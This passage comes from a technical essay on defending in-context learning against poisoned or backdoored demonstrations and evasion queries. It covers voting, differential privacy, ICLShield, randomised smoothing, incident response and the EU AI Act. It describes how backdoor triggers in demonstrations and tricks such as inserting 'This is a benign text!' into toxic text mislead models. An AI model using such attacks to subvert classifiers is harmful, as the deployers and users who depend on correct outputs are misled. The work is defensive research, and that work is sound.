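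So a system that protects the privacy of its demonstrations also gets some protection against poisoning, though perhaps not much. In its strict form, differential privacy means that for any answer $y$ and any two sets of demonstrations $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example,

$$P(y \mid D) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,P(y \mid D')$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 4$, changing one demonstration can multiply the probability of an answer by up to $e^{4}$, or about 55, so an attacker could raise a wrong answer's probability from 1% to 55%. A clear majority in an ordinary vote gives a much better guarantee against this.

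*Private PoEtry* (2026) measured what private voting costs in accuracy at $\varepsilon = 4$:

| Prompt | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| 8 demonstrations, private voting | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| 25 demonstrations, private voting | 85.3% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| 25 demonstrations, ordinary prompt | 87.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

With eight demonstrations, private voting was no better than giving the model no demonstrations, and on two datasets it was much worse. With 25, it worked fairly well. Part of the loss comes from the noise added for privacy, which a defence against poisoning alone wouldn't need, so voting without it should do better. The paper's own method was significantly more accurate than voting. It scores every label separately with each demonstration and limits how low a score can go before adding the scores up.

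### Outweighing bad demonstrations with clean ones

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, leave the suspect demonstrations in the prompt and add clean ones. They designed this for backdoor attacks such as ICLAttack. Building on Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, they propose that a model infers two concepts from a poisoned prompt: the real task, $\theta_1$, and the attacker's rule, $\theta_2$. Its answer mixes the two:

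$$P(y \mid S, x) = P(y \mid x, \theta_1)\,P(\theta_1 \mid S, x) + P(y \mid x, \theta_2)\,P(\theta_2 \mid S, x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of demonstrations and $x$ the query. From this they derive an upper bound on the probability that the attack succeeds when the query contains the trigger:

$$P(\text{success}) \leq \frac{1}{1 + R}, \qquad R = \frac{P(\theta_1 \mid S)}{P(\theta_2 \mid S)}$$

If the demonstrations favour the attacker's rule four to one, $R$ is 1/4 and the bound is 80%. If each added clean demonstration is twice as likely under the real task as under the attacker's rule, three of them raise $R$ to 2 and lower the bound to 33%. Six raise $R$ to 16 and lower the bound to about 6%.

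The weak point is the assumption that clean demonstrations favour the real task. A good backdoor gives normal answers when the trigger is absent, so the attacker's rule predicts clean demonstrations as well as the real task does, and $R$ wouldn't change. Ren and colleagues partly address this by choosing half of the clean examples for their similarity to the poisoned ones, where the attacker's rule is more likely to give the wrong answer. They choose the other half for the model's existing confidence in the correct label.

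The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the two concepts are independent, but if there are only two concepts, their probabilities have to sum to 1. The bound is therefore more useful as an explanation of the method than as a guarantee.

The experiments are more persuasive. On SST-2, the film-review sentences, the results against ICLAttack were:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
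|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 92.2% | 36.0% | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| OPT 6.7B | 99.8% | 30.4% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| OPT 66B | 100% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6% | 17.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Across its main experiments, ICLShield reduced attack success by an average of 29 points. Two older defences, one that deletes improbable words and one that translates the text into another language and back, reduced it by about 3 points each. In the one model tested with different numbers of clean examples, the benefit levelled off after six. However, ICLShield could also greatly reduce accuracy, which fell from 69.1% to 51.9% for GPT-NeoX 20B on AGNews. The attack hardly worked on GPT-4o even without a defence, so ICLShield could reduce its success only slightly.

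ICLShield needs examples the defender trusts. A site with six such examples could usually discard the suspect examples and use only those six. The method makes more sense when the defender can't remove the suspect examples, for instance because they are built into a supplier's prompt.

### Defences against malicious queries

Randomised smoothing, a well-known provable defence against evasion, classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Levine and Feizi describe their voting method as related to it. Voting over groups varies the examples and keeps the query fixed, whereas smoothing varies the query.

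Suppose a review has 20 words and each copy keeps five of them at random. If the attacker has changed two words, the share of copies that contain neither is

$$\binom{18}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5} = \frac{8568}{15504} \approx 0.553$$

The attacker can influence only the other 45% or so. If at least 95% of the copies of the original review got the right label, the majority will still be right. But a model may not judge a review well from five words. The guarantee also covers only small edits, so it doesn't apply to one attack in *ICL-Evader* that buries the harmful text in a long harmless passage.

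A defender who treats the whole prompt as a single input could smooth all of it, demonstrations included, by deleting words at random. This suits demonstrations badly because it would remove labels and break up the format. A label is also only one word among dozens, yet swapping it may matter more than rewriting half a review. Treating the attack as poisoning clearly leads to a better defence here, which is to vote over groups of demonstrations. Voting leaves each demonstration intact and measures the attack by the number of demonstrations changed.

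A committee of different models can help against both kinds of attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a committee's answer to an altered input stays correct if more than half of its models withstand the alteration. But different models often share weaknesses. The attacks in *ICL-Evader* also worked on DeepSeek V3, for example.

Adversarial training, which gave Anwar and colleagues' regression networks some protection against hijacking, changes a model's weights. The booking site can't change the weights of a model it rents. *ICL-Evader* (He et al.) describes a substitute that works through the prompt: adding demonstrations of attacks with the correct labels. One attack in the paper inserts a false claim such as "This is a benign text!" into a toxic comment. The added demonstrations cut that attack's success rate from 62.2% to 4.6% and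 lowered accuracy by 2.4%.

To defend against queries that imitate the prompt's format, the group randomised the markers that separate the prompt's parts. This reduced the attack's success by up to 99.1% on advertisements for illegal goods. A combination of defences worked against all their attacks and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

Adding labelled attacks to the prompt is adversarial training with demonstrations in place of training data. This defence against evasion depends on demonstrations that the attacker can't corrupt, so a defender has to protect the prompt from poisoning first.

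### Less time and fewer examples

An application that assembles a new prompt for each query has perhaps a second or two to check it. RONI's hundredfold slowdown might be acceptable for a filter that retrains overnight, but not while a customer waits. Even TICDA's two to three seconds is a noticeable delay. It makes more sense to screen examples when they are added to the example store and run only quick checks at query time, such as whether the source is on an approved list.

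Voting is easier to set up for prompts than for trained models because it needs no extra training, but each answer takes more computation. Ghitu and Wicker have the same problem with voting over separately fine-tuned language models. Voting cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, but every answer required running all the models, and they call the delay an open challenge.

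The small number of examples in a prompt is a more basic limit. As *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, voting defences assume that the attacker's samples are a small fraction of the dataset. The attacks on SpamBayes contaminated 1% of its training set, but one bad demonstration among three is a third of the prompt. RONI also used 50 ordinary messages to measure how much accuracy normally varies, and three demonstrations are too few for that.

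Short prompts therefore depend more on people and access controls, and large pools more on statistics. A retrieval store needs both.

### After an attack

The classification also affects what a defender should repair and recheck:

| | Malicious demonstration | Malicious query | Poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repair | Restore the last trusted prompt, or delete the stored example | Block the item or correct its label | Return to an earlier model or retrain |
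| Answers to recheck | All those produced with the demonstration in the prompt | Those to this query and similar ones | Potentially all those the model has produced |
| Evidence to keep | Complete prompts and the history of edits | The query and its source | Training data and saved versions of the model |

Restoring the prompt fixes the booking site's labels from the next review on, but the 10,000 old ones stay wrong until the site runs those reviews again. Someone who thinks of the attack as evasion might correct the labels on a few reported reviews and leave the prompt as it is.

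The site also has to find out where the wrong labels went. If it used them to fine-tune another model, they are poisoned training data in the ordinary sense, and correcting the prompt won't repair that model. Correcting the prompt also won't remove anything an agent saved to its memory in the meantime.

Tracing this requires logging complete prompts. The logs contain the private demonstrations that differential privacy is meant to protect, so the site should restrict access to the logs and delete them after a set time.

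### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act covers both kinds of attack. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to specific attacks, including data poisoning, which the Act defines as manipulating the training data set, and evasion, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

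Demonstrations in a prompt are input data under the EU AI Act's definitions, so a malicious one fits the description of evasion better than that of data poisoning. Article 15(5)'s general duty to withstand tampering would cover the attack under either label, so a provider couldn't avoid the article by disputing the classification.

The distinction may matter more under Article 10, which sets quality requirements for training, validation and testing data. Those requirements don't clearly apply to a demonstration in a prompt, even if it affects the system's decisions as much as a training example would.

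The Digital Omnibus postponed all of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A recruitment tool that learns to rank job applicants from a few sample CVs in its prompt would have to comply by the 2027 date, because ranking applicants is a listed use. Sorting restaurant reviews is unlikely to count as high-risk.
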